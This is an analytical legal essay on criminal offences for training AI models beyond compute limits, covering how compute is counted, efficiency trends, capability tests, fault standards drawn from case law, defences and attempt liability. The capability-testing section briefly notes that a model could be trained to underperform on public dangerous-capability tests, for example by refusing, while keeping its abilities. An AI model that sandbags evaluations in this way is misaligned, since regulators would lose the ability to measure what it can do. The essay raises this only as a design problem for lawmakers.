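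A larger disagreement concerns which operations to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts differ on whether to include later training and the compute a model uses after release. The Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including the compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards most of the data. It leaves out safety testing and experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned. That excludes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, not final training runs or serving users. Thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, though a model that spends longer on a problem can often solve harder ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none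 of the existing regimes it compared attaches any duty to that stage.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the regimes it reviewed rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way of checking them. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could use their records to estimate the size of a customer's run, that regulators could keep a register of large clusters, and that a model which performs unusually well for its reported compute should prompt an investigation. If a developer has its own data centre, there are no cloud company records to check, so inspectors would need access to the developer's logs.

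Compute is very easy for a developer to know in advance, because nobody commits tens of thousands of chips without a plan. Erben and colleagues estimate, from limited public information, that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main run that the run would cross the threshold. The Commission expects companies to estimate a run's compute before they start it. The prosecutor in the opening example could learn from the company's planning documents whether the run would cross the threshold, before its engineers had launched anything.

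### How a fixed number loses its meaning

A count of operations measures how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a limit that blocks a given ability one year may permit it a few years later. The table shows how many operations it takes to match a model that took 10^25 at the start.

| If efficiency improves each year by a factor of | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
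|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |

The threefold rate is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. Sixfold is an assumption about a faster period, but a single group of techniques has already produced a larger gain, as the GPT-5 example shows.

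Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had made each earlier generation about a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations just for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A criminal limit on training compute set between the two models would have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, the stronger model.

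Developers used to use about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on the training that follows it. Around September 2024 they learned to use that later training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that this let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though it calls the figure rough. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because companies would run out of gains that need little compute and go back to larger runs. So compute still matters, but its relation to ability can shift tenfold in about a year, and nobody outside the companies would have known the size of the shift at the time.

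Even the steadier averages are disputed. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that well-known innovations, tested on small models or estimated from published work, accounted for less than 100-fold of a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest seemed to come from designs whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, lowering a limit at the average rate would mean overestimating what small developers can do.

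A fixed limit also covers more ordinary products every year, because chips get cheaper and companies use more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. The obvious response for a regulator with a small staff is to raise the limit. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 for the AI Act, so that officials can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. A ban meant to keep everyone below a certain ability could not use the same limit for long. It would have to lower the limit, and would then prohibit many more models that nobody is worried about.

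### Further training of an existing model

Suppose a developer has used 10^25 operations on pre-training and 10^23 on later training, the usual proportion before 2024. Tripling the later training would add 2 × 10^23 operations, about 2% of the total. Epoch AI thinks that tripling was at least as useful as tripling the pre-training, which would add 2 × 10^25. The improvement that takes less compute would therefore barely count towards a limit on total operations.

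The gains can cost much less still. In January 2025 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a published model further for 19 hours on eight H100 chips, for less than $450. They reported that it matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on several mathematics and coding tests. This does not mean it matched o1-preview overall, but the further training used less than a ten-thousandth of 10^25 operations.

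Later training therefore needs its own limit, either relative to the original model or as a fixed number of operations. The Commission uses a relative limit to decide when someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of that model's provider. Its indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission reasons that the same change takes more operations in a larger model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, more than thirty times the customary amount of later training. The Commission accepts that few modifications would currently reach it.

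The draft treaty's plain limit of 10^23 operations is much stricter, but it would be harder to enforce. Sixteen chips running at 10^15 operations a second each, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, would reach it in about ten weeks. However, a plain limit is the only version that a student adapting a published model can check herself, because she can count her own operations but may not know how many went into the original.

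Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale up the training that follows pre-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, this later stage would catch up with pre-training in eight months, and Epoch thinks such growth could not last much beyond a year. A separate limit for the later stage makes less sense once the two are of similar size. Erben and colleagues already describe a discrete "training run" as an increasingly ambiguous idea.

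### A rule for adding runs together

Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model in January and 5 × 10^24 to train it further in June. If the statute limits each run to 10^25, the company has broken no law, although the finished model has had 1.1 × 10^25. An aggregation rule would make the count of operations follow the model, as the count of days follows the embryo. It might read like this:

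1. A model's compute includes all computation that adjusted its internal values, whoever carried it out and whenever or wherever they did so.
2. If a developer builds a model from the internal values of one or more earlier models, their compute counts as well.
3. Computation that produces training data for the model counts, unless the data was already public.
4. Work by different people counts together if they are acting under a common plan.
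5. A person who adapts a model that an unconnected person has published answers only for their own computation, which must stay within the limit for later training.
6. Testing a model and answering users' requests do not count, unless the developer trains a model on the results.
7. No operation counts twice.

Most of this follows the Commission's approach to counting. The rule on published models would protect the student who would apparently become a criminal under the American pause. But it would leave a gap, because a series of strangers could each add a little to the same published model until it passed any limit, and none of them would be responsible for the total. Closing that gap would mean punishing the last person for what everyone before them did.

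Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one. The Commission's rule on training data does not count the compute that trained the larger model towards the smaller model's total, though Epoch asks whether it should be counted. Including it would prevent a developer from passing the benefits of a very large run to a small model and reporting only the small run. But the internet is full of text written by chatbots, and a developer that had used any of it could not work out its own total. A drafter could include the larger model's compute only where the same developer, or someone acting with it, had trained both models.

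Products that companies update for years raise a different problem. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 operations and receives 2 × 10^23 more each month would reach a limit of 10^25 in ten months, though no single update would look important. The company could predict the date, but it would then have to stop updating the model or start again.

Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to design systems that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. In tax law, Britain's general anti-abuse rule addresses this problem by letting the authorities disregard abusive arrangements even if they comply with the statute. Copying the rule into a criminal offence would be a mistake, because developers would have to guess which arrangements a jury would find abusive, and prosecutors would again have to prove purpose. The rule would do less harm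 as a ground for an administrative order to stop training, with a criminal offence for ignoring the order.

### Capability tests as a legal limit

A limit on what a model can do would address campaigners' fears much more directly. The statute might prohibit training a model that can break into a specified type of network without help, or that completes more than half of a set of research tasks. Either the developer or a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could run the tests.

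The test result depends partly on chance. Suppose the limit is 50 tasks out of 100, and the model's true success rate is 47%. It will still complete 50 or more about three times in ten, so one test could put it over the limit and the next under it. Testers can reduce this error by using more tasks, but a low score may still only reflect poor instructions, because a model can fail with one set and succeed with a better one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can't deal with kinds of failure nobody has thought of. It prefers compute for that reason, while conceding that compute is an indirect measure.

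It is also hard to decide whether to publish the test. If the tasks are public, a developer can train its model to do badly on them, perhaps by teaching it to refuse, while keeping the underlying ability. But if they are secret, the developer cannot find out where the criminal threshold is.

Above all, a developer cannot know before training whether a model will pass the limit. It can forecast from smaller models, but abilities sometimes exceed the forecast. An offence of producing a model above the limit would punish companies for results they did not expect. It would also discourage testing, since a company that ran no tests would have no incriminating results. A better law would require tests at set intervals during training, and make it an offence to skip one or to continue without telling the regulator after a model had passed the limit. The company would then know whether its model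 was above the limit before deciding whether to continue. The drawback is that a model above the limit would already exist, as a saved checkpoint, before the duty to stop applied.

### Method or purpose

The British draft's rule on automated AI research is the clearest example of a limit on method. An inspector would check project plans, staffing, approvals and the logs of what the AI agents did, rather than a metered quantity. The developer knows in advance whether it would break the rule, because it chooses how to organise the work. Unlike a compute threshold, the rule does not go out of date as chips or training methods improve.

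A ban on particular development methods is hard to word. Reasoning methods transformed the later stages of training in 2024, so a list of prohibited techniques written a year earlier would probably have missed them, just as the 1990 embryo legislation missed cloning. A broad description can cover too much. "AI systems conducting AI research" could include a program that tests a thousand settings overnight, which engineers have used for years, unless the statute specifies how much independence is too much. It would also leave out a very large conventional training run directed throughout by people. An offence based on the developer's purpose has the problems described in the discussion of terrorism offences, because a company can change its stated aims more easily than its practice.

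| Limit on | Who measures it, and how | Known before starting? | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Developer, from chips or from model size and data; cloud companies and inspectors could check | Yes, to within about 30% | More efficient methods, most experiments, use after training |
| Later training | Person doing it, by the same methods | Yes for a plain number; a relative one requires knowing the original's compute | Cheap improvements; work spread among unconnected people |
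| Measured capability | Developer or government testers, from a set of tasks | No, only a forecast | Abilities that nobody tests for or manages to draw out |
| Method or purpose | Inspectors, from plans, approvals and logs | Yes, if the description is precise | Large conventional runs and new methods |

### Defining the ban by outcome or by conduct

All four limits are proxies for what lawmakers want to prevent. Lawmakers could instead ban the outcome itself by making it a crime to develop an AI system that exceeds human ability or could overpower the state.

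The best reason to define the offence by its outcome is that any technical rule has limits, and a company with enough money will hire lawyers to find a way around them. A few evasions are tolerable under most rules, but one could be too many here if campaigners are right about superintelligence. An outcome definition does not go out of date when efficiency improves, and it applies equally to a vast training run and to a clever method that needs only a few chips. People would also be convicted of the wrong the public cares about, rather than of exceeding a number most voters have never heard of.

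Nobody can observe the outcome until it exists. Before then, guilt would depend on a prediction about which leading experts disagree, and afterwards a trial might come too late to matter. A company that wanted to obey the law could not tell whether its next model was permitted. Conduct rules solve this by prohibiting something that a company can count and an inspector can verify, but they also prohibit some harmless runs and permit some dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats this compromise as unavoidable, because most risks increase gradually while a threshold draws a sharp boundary.

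Which error matters more depends on how superintelligence would arise. If it needs training runs ten or a thousand times larger than today's, even a badly chosen compute limit would stop it, because there would be a wide gap between ordinary products and the prohibited size. If it needs only a new idea that works on modest hardware, no compute limit would help, and an outcome ban would do little more than threaten punishment. The reasoning methods of 2024 fall between these cases, because OpenAI developed them at great expense and others reproduced part of the benefit within months.

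The literature in favour of compute thresholds treats them as a filter rather than a test of guilt. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve "further scrutiny". A filter can err in both directions if someone takes a second look, but a conviction is meant to be final. The limit would therefore work better as the point above which a developer needs a licence, with the offence being to train beyond it without one. The regulator could use capability tests and rules on method when deciding whether to grant the licence. The Act would still name the outcome, by requiring the regulator to guard against it and forbidding the regulator to license it. The embryo legislation likewise combines a licensing requirement with things that can never be licensed.

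### Who may change the number

Several sources that favour thresholds agree that somebody must keep them up to date. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends revising the counting standards as well as the limits. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the number twice a year. Over six months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency improved threefold a year, and by 2.4 if it improved sixfold. Legislatures cannot pass new statutes at that pace, so the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act's threshold determines who must do paperwork, but an official who lowered a criminal threshold would make previously lawful conduct a crime.

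American courts have allowed this for drugs. New drugs used to spread while officials worked through the slow procedure for banning them, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General restrict a drug for a year, with a possible six-month extension. The DEA, acting for the Attorney General, used this power to restrict a stimulant called Euphoria. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted of making it, argued unsuccessfully that only Congress could create a crime.

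In *Touby v United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. It did not decide whether Congress must give stricter instructions when it delegates power over crimes, because the instructions in this case would have met a stricter standard. The Attorney General had to find that the restriction was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and give 30 days' notice. Congress had also set the penalties, and a defendant could challenge the order in the criminal case. In 2025 the Court declined, by six votes to three, to tighten the general rule that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" for officials to follow.

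An AI statute that only told an official to adjust the number every year would be legally weaker than the drug law. The statute should state the limit's purpose, list the evidence the official must consider, such as efficiency trends and test results, and require notice. Emergency reductions should expire unless the legislature confirms them. Britain already does much of this for drugs. Ministers add substances to the controlled list by an order that both Houses must approve, and since 2011 they have been able to control a new drug for up to a year while advisers study it. British defendants, too, can usually argue that the regulation they broke was invalid.

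A change to the limit can be lawful and still be unfair to the people it affects. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing someone for an act that was not a crime when they did it, and requires offences to be clear enough that people can foresee what would make them guilty. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a case about a supermarket manager who sold medicinal products, the European Court of Human Rights held that a law can be clear enough even if a person needs legal advice to understand it, especially for professional activities. AI developers have many lawyers, so a limit published in regulations would easily meet this standard.

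An automatic limit might not suit a criminal offence. Erben and colleagues suggest linking the threshold to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of its size. That works for deciding which models to examine. But a criminal limit set this way would depend on figures that a developer's rivals keep secret, and it would rise whenever one of them trained a bigger model, which would defeat the purpose of a ban.

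The offence also needs a rule for runs in progress when the limit changes. Suppose ministers lower the limit from 10^25 operations to 3 × 10^24 while a company is halfway through a run planned at 8 × 10^24. If the new limit applied at once, the company's next operation would be criminal. The regulations could exempt runs that started before the change, but developers would then hurry to start runs before it took effect. Requiring the company to stop within a few days, without punishing what it had already done, would be harsher on investors but would give nobody a reason to rush.

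Parliament or Congress could avoid much of the problem by writing the reductions into the Act. The limit might be 10^25 in 2027, 3.3 × 10^24 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^24 in 2029. Developers would know the rules years ahead, and officials would not be creating crimes. But this schedule is based on efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the 2029 limit would be about four times too high to keep developers at the 2027 level of ability. Ministers would therefore still need a power to correct the limit, with the legislature's approval.

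## What should the accused have to know, and which defences should there be?

Suppose Parliament makes it an offence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations without a licence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted to build superintelligence. But people can exceed the limit without realising it, so the Act would still have to specify what the accused must have known about the compute used.

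In *United States v Freed* (1971), a case about possessing unregistered hand grenades, Justice Brennan of the U.S. Supreme Court divided the offence into three facts. The accused had certain items, the items were grenades, and the grenades were not on the federal register. He considered what fault the prosecutor had to prove for each. The training offence has three matching facts: somebody carried out the training, its compute passed the limit, and there was no licence.

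The first fact is rarely in doubt, because nobody runs ten thousand chips for three weeks by accident. The third is not much harder. All the judges in *Freed* accepted that the accused could be guilty without knowing that the grenades were unregistered, and a company can easily check whether it has a licence. The difficult choice concerns the second fact, and there are five main standards:

- Intention: the accused meant the run to pass the limit.
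- Knowledge: the accused knew that it had passed the limit or would do so. Courts generally also treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.
- Recklessness: the accused foresaw a risk of passing the limit and took it without good reason.
- Negligence: a reasonable person in the same position would have realised.
- Strict liability: it does not matter what the accused thought about the limit. If the Act allows no defence either, the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal in *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010) would call the liability "absolute", though it noted that some people use the two terms loosely.

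### When the statute is silent

Stephanie Sweet, a teacher in Oxford, sublet rooms in a farmhouse that she seldom visited. Police found cannabis there in June 1967, and magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking it, although the prosecution accepted that she had not known about the smoking. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Lord Reid said that when an Act does not mention fault, courts presume that it punishes only people who were in some way to blame. He accepted that this presumption is easier to rebut for minor regulatory offences, but said that a truly criminal conviction carries a stigma and that each plainly unjust conviction damages public confidence in the law.

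The closest English case to a compute limit is *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000), where the disputed fact was also a number, a child's age. A 15-year-old boy had repeatedly asked a 13-year-old girl on a bus to perform a sex act, and the offence applied to children under 14. The Act did not mention what the accused believed about the child's age. The House of Lords allowed a defence of honest belief that she was 14 or over, rather than imposing strict liability or requiring the belief to be reasonable. Lord Nicholls reasoned that convicting someone for an honest but unreasonable belief would punish him for negligence, which Parliament can do only if it makes that clear.

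If an AI statute were also silent on what the accused must know, a developer who honestly thought that a run had used 8 × 10^24 operations would be innocent, even if the arithmetic was careless. Jurors could still decide that nobody running a data centre would have believed such an unlikely figure. But a drafter who wants to punish carelessness has to write that into the Act, as Parliament did for sexual offences in 2003. A belief that a child of 13 to 15 was at least 16 now has to be reasonable, and no belief about age excuses an offence against a child under 13.

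The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022) shows how a statute's wording can displace the presumption. Three men carried the flag of the PKK, a banned Kurdish organisation, at a demonstration in London. It is an offence to carry an article in public in a way that arouses "reasonable suspicion" of supporting such a group. The court held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the men knew what the flag represented, because the test was what an observer would reasonably suspect. They only had to know that they were carrying a flag, so a man would not be guilty if a stranger had stuck one in his backpack without his knowledge.

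The judges also refused to require proof that the men knew the PKK was banned, since ignorance of the law is no excuse. Under the same rule, developers could be convicted because they missed a change to the compute limit. Suppose ministers cut the limit from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24, and an engineer who has not heard about it finishes a run of 5 × 10^24. She knew how much compute the run used, so she would be guilty even under the knowledge standard. British law gives people a defence if the government had neither published the regulation nor taken reasonable steps to make it known, but engineers need more protection, such as a notice period and direct warnings to licensed developers.

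### Why the sentence and the danger matter

Federal agents and police found an AR-15 rifle at the home of a man named Staples. These rifles normally fire one shot per trigger pull, but someone had altered his to fire continuously, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said it had never fired that way while he owned it. The trial judge told the jury that this did not matter as long as he knew he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

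The U.S. Supreme Court in *Staples v. United States* (1994) reversed the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas's majority opinion relied partly on the nature of the object. People who have hand grenades can expect grenades to be regulated, so it is fair to make them find out the rules. But about half of American homes contained a gun, and buying a rifle in most states would not alert the buyer to regulation. He gave the example of a car owner who does not know that his exhaust emissions have risen above the legal limit since the last inspection. The Court would hesitate to imprison that owner unless Congress had clearly called for it.

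The courts also considered the maximum sentence. It was ten years for the unregistered machine gun, whereas the early offences that required no fault usually carried a fine or a short jail term. In *Pwr*, the offence carried at most six months, while related offences that required fault carried up to 14 years, and the judges thought the difference in fault explained the difference in sentence.

A long prison sentence suggests that the legislature meant to punish blameworthy people. When a danger is obvious, people have reason to check the rules, and those who don't are partly to blame for what follows. A drafter can therefore drop more of the fault element when the sentence is short and the danger is obvious.

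Neither factor is conclusive. The Privy Council in *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984) imposed strict liability on builders although the offence carried up to three years in prison. The builders had departed from the approved plans, and there was no evidence that they realised the change was material, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases*. Lord Scarman held that strict liability was justified only if the offence dealt with a matter of social concern, such as public safety, and strict liability would encourage people to be more vigilant. Parliament can also combine a long sentence with an objective test. A couple who sent money to their son in Syria faced up to 14 years in prison if they had "reasonable cause to suspect" that someone might use it for terrorism. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that they need not actually have suspected it.

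On these principles, a run of 10^25 operations resembles the grenades more than the rifle. Such a run takes thousands of chips and weeks of planning, and any company able to do one will have lawyers who know about the limit. It would be fair to expect that company to count its operations. But the American proposal has a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice what Staples faced, which is a strong reason to require more than a miscount for conviction. Small developers need even more protection. If the Act counted a published model's original compute against a student who adapts it, she would be in much the same position as the owner of a rifle that had been secretly altered.

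### Three people who passed the limit

An engineer starts from a model that another team has trained. Her manager tells her that its training took 4 × 10^24 operations, and she adds 3 × 10^24, which should keep the total well below 10^25. The original training actually took 9 × 10^24, so the total for the finished model is 1.2 × 10^25.

An executive reads in a weekly report that a training run "may be close to the line". He tells his staff to stop sending him compute totals and approves another month of training. The run passes the limit in the second week.

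A team plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations on ten thousand chips that together perform 5 × 10^18 operations a second. The software that should end the job fails at 8 p.m. on Friday, and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday. The extra 60 hours add about 1.08 × 10^24 operations and take the total just past the limit.

| Fault required as to the limit | Engineer given a false figure | Executive who avoided asking | Team with the software error |
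|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge | Not guilty | Guilty if he strongly suspected the truth | Not guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty, unless she doubted the figure | Guilty | Not guilty, unless they knew the software was unreliable |
| Negligence | Not guilty if it was reasonable to trust the figure | Guilty | Guilty if a careful team would have had a second cut-off |
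| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The offence should not require intention, because the executive may not have cared whether the run passed the limit, as long as he got a better model. Requiring knowledge would probably cover him, under the rule about people who deliberately avoid finding out, but his lawyers would argue that he was merely busy. Requiring only recklessness would cover him, since he had learned of the risk from the report and had no good reason to take it.

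Strict liability treats the engineer as harshly as the executive, and it fails Lord Scarman's test in her case, because vigilance would not have helped her if she had no access to the other team's logs. The manager who lied is the real offender. English law can generally convict someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime, but the Act should also make it an offence to give a false compute figure, so that prosecutors do not have to rely on that rule. The argument for strict liability is stronger for the team, because the threat of punishment might persuade other teams to fit an independent cut-off. A negligence standard would give them the same incentive without convicting the engineer.

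The team could also become guilty under a stricter standard on Monday morning if they see the total and let the job go on, because from then on they are knowingly training beyond the limit.

Recklessness would also cover some companies that think of themselves as careful. Compute estimates can be out by 30%, so a company that plans a run just below the limit knows that the run might exceed it. If the company does not meter the run as it proceeds, it has taken a risk it could easily have avoided.

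Campaigners for a ban could reasonably object that a careless run might be as dangerous as a deliberate one. The barrister prosecuting Sweet made a similar argument for strict liability. He said it would catch more of the guilty, and that a court could give an innocent person an absolute discharge, which is a conviction with no punishment. Lord Reid was unpersuaded, partly because hundreds of thousands of people who let rooms would have been at risk. Far fewer companies train large models, so strict liability for training would convict fewer innocent people. But those convicted would face a much longer sentence, and convicting them would do little to prevent the next accident.

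There should probably be two offences. Anyone who trains beyond the limit intentionally, knowingly or recklessly could go to prison. A company whose training run exceeds the limit without intent, knowledge or recklessness would be fined unless it had taken all reasonable precautions. The British draft's definition of recklessness, which covers developers who never thought about the risk, would be too wide for the prison offence.

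Having to prove recklessness or knowledge would not make prosecution much harder. Justice Thomas pointed out that a jury can infer knowledge from circumstances, and that firing a machine gun makes its nature obvious to the owner. For AI, the equivalent evidence is the job log, which shows how many chips ran and for how long. A company could avoid creating that evidence by keeping no logs, so failing to meter a large run should be a separate breach-of-duty offence.

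### Authorisation and testing

American law makes people get approval before they take possession of a grenade or machine gun. As *Freed* explains, the person handing it over must send officials the recipient's photograph and fingerprints and wait for the approved form. The new owner therefore knows from the first day that possession is lawful. A training licence would give developers the same certainty and make the offence much fairer, provided that the licence has to be approved before training starts.

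Exemptions that a company can get through its own paperwork are easier to abuse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill deals with liability for harm, not permission to train, and it would be nearly useless as a model for a training licence because no official would have to look at the run. A proper licence would name the project and its maximum compute, expire after a set time, and be invalid if the company had lied to get it.

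Developers will sometimes ask a regulator what counts towards the limit and get the wrong answer. The Model Penal Code provides a defence for someone who reasonably relies on an official interpretation of the law that later proves mistaken. An AI statute should include a similar defence, limited to written advice given in response to a full description of the run. This defence would be hard to exploit because the developer would have to tell the regulator what it plans to do.

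Safety testing needs only a narrow exception. Running a finished model to see what it can do is not training, so it would not break the limit. But testers sometimes have to train a model a little further, for example to find out whether a criminal could remove its refusals, and if the model is just below the limit, this could be an offence. The Act could permit approved testers to do a small amount of extra training, provided they keep the result secure and delete it afterwards. It should not exempt "safety research" in general, because a company could claim, perhaps sincerely, that it needed to build a more powerful model to study its dangers.

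### Precautions and small overshoots

If the Act punishes any excess but excuses a company that took reasonable precautions, the result is close to an offence of negligence. The two differ when evidence is missing. Suppose the logs of a run have disappeared, and nobody can establish whether the cut-off software ever worked. The company would be acquitted of a negligence offence because the prosecutor could not prove carelessness, but it would be convicted under the Act if it had to prove its precautions.

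Lord Reid suggested this shift in the burden of proof as one way to avoid strict liability, and was surprised that Parliament did not use it more often. The House of Lords has since accepted that a driver accused of being in charge of a vehicle while over the alcohol limit can fairly be made to prove that he was not likely to drive, because this depends so much on what he himself knows (Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*). A company knows its own precautions at least as well as a driver knows his plans, so it could fairly be made to prove them, but a junior engineer may have no access to the records and should only have to raise the issue.

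The defence makes evasion easier for companies with large compliance departments, whose procedures can look excellent on paper. Regulations could reduce this problem by naming a few precautions that inspectors can test, such as a meter independent of the training software and an automatic stop set below the limit. Companies without these precautions would lose the defence.

A simpler rule could cover small overshoots. Northern Ireland's law on overweight lorries, as set out in a judgment published by Judiciary NI, excuses an excess of up to 5% if the load was within the limit when loading finished and nobody has added to it since. Without those conditions, hauliers would treat 105% as the real limit. An AI version might excuse an excess of up to 5% if the company had filed a plan below the limit before starting and nobody had later decided to extend the run. It would protect the team with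 the software error, whose run exceeded 10^25 by less than 1%. The engineer's excess of 20% would be too large, but she already has a defence because she reasonably relied on her manager.

### Reporting an accidental breach

A developer who discovers an overshoot should have a reason to tell the regulator within a day. If the report only serves as evidence for a prosecution, many developers will keep quiet, and nobody outside the company may learn that the model exists. Politicians already want more reporting. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require leading companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

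The same conflict arose in American gun law. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a duty to register certain weapons forced people to incriminate themselves, because officials passed the information to prosecutors. Congress rewrote the law so that prosecutors could not use a person's registration as evidence of an offence committed before or at the time of filing, and the Court upheld the new version in *Freed*. This protection did not cover later offences. An AI statute could copy it, but investigators could still use a company's report to work out where to look, and then use the company's own logs against it, so a developer worried about prosecution would want a complete defence.

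A company should have a complete defence only if the overshoot was accidental, it stopped the run as soon as it knew, and it reported the overshoot within a few days and before an inspector asked. It should also have to give up what it gained, because otherwise a company that wanted a model beyond the limit could stage a software failure and keep the result. Engineers save checkpoints during a run, so the company could go back to the last one from before the limit and delete everything after it. The team with the software error would lose some of a weekend's computing but keep the model it had planned to build.

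Deletion can't remove what the engineers learned from the extra training, and the regulator may not be able to tell whether a copy survives. A company that claims a second accident within a year or two should therefore lose the defence unless it can show that it fixed the cause of the first. With those conditions, a defence for prompt reporting would probably make the offence fairer and easier to enforce, since the regulator would hear about overshoots that no inspector would have found.

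## Would an offence of training beyond specified parameters avoid the difficulties of attempt?

An offence of training beyond specified parameters would avoid most of the five difficulties of attempt once a training run had passed the limit. To act sooner, a prosecutor would have to charge an attempt or a conspiracy to break the limit, which would bring back some of the difficulties in a milder form.

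### A model clause and one run

The following clause is only an illustration, and no legislature is considering it.

> (1) No person may knowingly or recklessly conduct unauthorised training above 10^24 operations.
>
> (2) Training is unauthorised unless the regulator licensed it before it began.
>
> (3) A person who breaks subsection (1) is liable on conviction on indictment to up to five years in prison.

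The offence is complete when training continues after the count of operations has passed 10^24, the draft treaty's ceiling. The count includes earlier training runs of the same model. "Knowingly or recklessly" refers to what the accused knew or suspected about the count.

Suppose two companies each buy chips for a cluster that performs 10^19 useful operations a second, like the one in the opening example. Each configures a 72-hour training run without a licence. The directors of the first, the candid company, have recorded a resolution in their minutes to build superintelligence, with this run as an early step. The directors of the second, the commercial company, want a better coding assistant. Each run reaches 7.2 × 10^23 operations at hour 20, passes 10^24 after 27 hours and 47 minutes, and would end at about 2.6 × 10^24. This cluster would need almost four months to reach the threshold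 in Hawley's bill.

A prosecutor could have four other charges available. The first is attempting to develop superintelligence, if Parliament has made developing it a crime. The second copies section 5 of the Terrorism Act and covers any preparatory conduct by someone who intends to develop superintelligence. The third, modelled on the 2026 offence about abuse images, covers making, adapting or possessing a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" superintelligence. The fourth is breach of a duty to file a plan and fit an automatic stop before starting a run on a cluster this large, which neither company has done.

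| Moment | Attempt to develop superintelligence | Copy of section 5 | Tool clause | Fixed-limit clause | Breach-of-duty clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Nobody | Candid company | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Run configured | Nobody | Candid company | Candid company, probably | Nobody | Nobody |
| Hour 0 | Nobody in England, probably | Candid company | Candid company, probably | Nobody | Both |
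| Hour 20 | As at hour 0 | Candid company | Candid company, probably | Nobody | Both |
| Hour 28 | As at hour 0 | Candid company | Candid company, probably | Both | Both |
| Hour 72 | As at hour 0 | Candid company | Candid company, probably | Both | Both |

When the chips arrive, only the offence copied from section 5 applies, and only to the directors who wrote down what they wanted. No general offence covers the other directors. Section 6 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* abolished "any offence at common law of procuring materials for crime", so buying chips for an unlawful run is not a crime in itself.

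To configure the run, an engineer writes a file specifying what the cluster will train, on which data and for how long. That file is a "thing" if the tool clause copies the 2026 definition, which includes information in electronic form. The candid directors probably had it made for a forbidden use, but the engineer is guilty only if she shared their purpose.

An English court would probably call the run preparation for superintelligence, even at hour 72. Starting it might look like turning on the engine in *Mason*, but it uses about an eighth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and the candid directors regard it as an early step. An American court might find a substantial step, because the minutes strongly corroborate the directors' purpose.

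At hour 28 the fixed-limit clause applies to both companies, whatever the minutes contain. Anyone who decided to let the run continue, and knew or suspected where the count stood, risks conviction. A technician who replaces failed chips on the night shift and has never seen the total is not guilty. If the only evidence is an estimate that could be 30% out, a careful prosecutor would want the run to have reached about hour 40 before charging anyone.

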